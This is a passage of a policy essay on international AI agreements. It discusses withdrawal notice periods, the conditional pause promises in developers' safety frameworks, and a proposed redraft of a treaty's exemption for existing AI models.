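The notice period for withdrawal raises the same problem. Finke suggests four months, roughly how long the fastest large AI data centre so far took to complete. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly started to catch up, but a member could also use it to leave as soon as its own preparations were complete. Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months. They would also require a departing country to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If others could enforce that, leaving would not help a country in a race. Scher and colleagues concede that this is difficult in practice, and point out that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation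 Treaty.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Amodei's plan of September 2026 sets out steps in order of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The parties move to the next step by agreeing on it. The plan makes having a lead a condition for slowing down, and leaders would keep their advantage for as long as they could hold it. A ban on bioweapons would protect latecomers as much as everyone else, but a full pause would leave them behind unless other terms made up for it.

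His company, Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to itself. It used to promise that it would pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

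That is a fair objection to pausing alone, but the new condition works poorly as a trigger. If three developers all adopt it and are within a month of one another, none has a significant lead, so none pauses, and this is when a race is most dangerous. If one is far enough ahead to pause, its lead shrinks until the condition no longer applies, so a rival can end the pause by speeding up. The condition also gives a company that sincerely wants to be able to pause a reason to get further ahead first.

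OpenAI has made promises of both kinds. Its 2018 charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise reduces the harm of coming second, but OpenAI would decide whether the rival was careful enough and close enough. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one careless release could lower standards at several companies.

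A matching promise would work better. Three developers could each promise to pause within a week if an independent auditor confirmed that the other two had signed the same promise and that all three had reached a named level of capability. No developer would have to pause alone or need a lead before pausing. The promise would fail if an important developer refused to sign, and competition authorities might need to approve it.

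### Redrafting the exemption for existing models

The exemption in the MIRI draft is the clearest candidate for repair, because the problem comes from a few words and the rest of the agreement already contains most of the tools to fix it. A replacement for the last sentence of Article II(7) and the related limit in Article IV could read:

1. An "Existing AI" is one whose developer had completed its pre-training by [the day on which the United States and China jointly announced negotiations] and registers it within 60 days of entry into force.
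2. Parties may allow people to use an Existing AI until the first review conference, and after that if the Executive Council agrees. They shall not allow the use of any other AI whose training exceeded the Strict Threshold, unless the Technical Body authorised that training.
3. The further training that goes into any version of an Existing AI after the date in paragraph 1 shall not exceed 10²³ FLOP in total. Safety repairs that the Technical Body approves in advance do not count.
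4. No one may use the output of a privately held Existing AI to train another AI above the Monitored Threshold.
5. From signature until entry into force, each signatory shall prohibit training runs above the Strict Threshold, and the publication of any model that paragraph 2 would prohibit.

The new date in paragraph 1 removes the reward for finishing a large model during ratification. The announcement should come as a surprise, or at least the date should not be named before the day itself, because developers would start the same rush earlier if officials discussed a date for months. "Completed its pre-training" replaces "created" because a developer could claim that a saved copy of a half-trained model already existed. Registration requires the developer to prove its claim while the records are recent.

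Paragraph 2 puts an end date on the advantage. The draft already provides for a review conference after three years, and because the council decides by consensus, either power could let the exemption expire. The owners of private models and their customers would probably object. The end date would have little effect on individual users of models that anyone can download, although inspectors could still keep those models off large chip clusters.

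Paragraph 3 closes a gap in the draft by counting the total post-training compute for each version of a model. As written, the draft limits the size of each run, and runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A developer could therefore carry out a hundred runs of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and add almost ten times the permitted amount to a model without asking anyone. Inspectors might argue that this was really a single run, but the developer could reply that the text limits only individual runs. The exception for repairs lets owners fix dangerous flaws without using up their allowance.

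Paragraph 4 stops the owner of a very large private model from passing its abilities on to new models. The draft already requires developers to show inspectors their training data for any run above the Monitored Threshold, so inspectors could check that data for text written by a model, although they would struggle to recognise all of it.

Paragraph 5 covers the period before the agreement binds. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed a treaty must already avoid acts that would defeat its object and purpose, but governments could argue for years about whether a training run does that. A numerical limit leaves less room for dispute. The ban on publication is necessary because a developer could otherwise escape paragraph 2 by releasing a model's weights the day before entry into force, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The standstill binds nobody between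 the announcement and signature. A developer could still train a large model in those months, but it would know that it might have to switch the model off.
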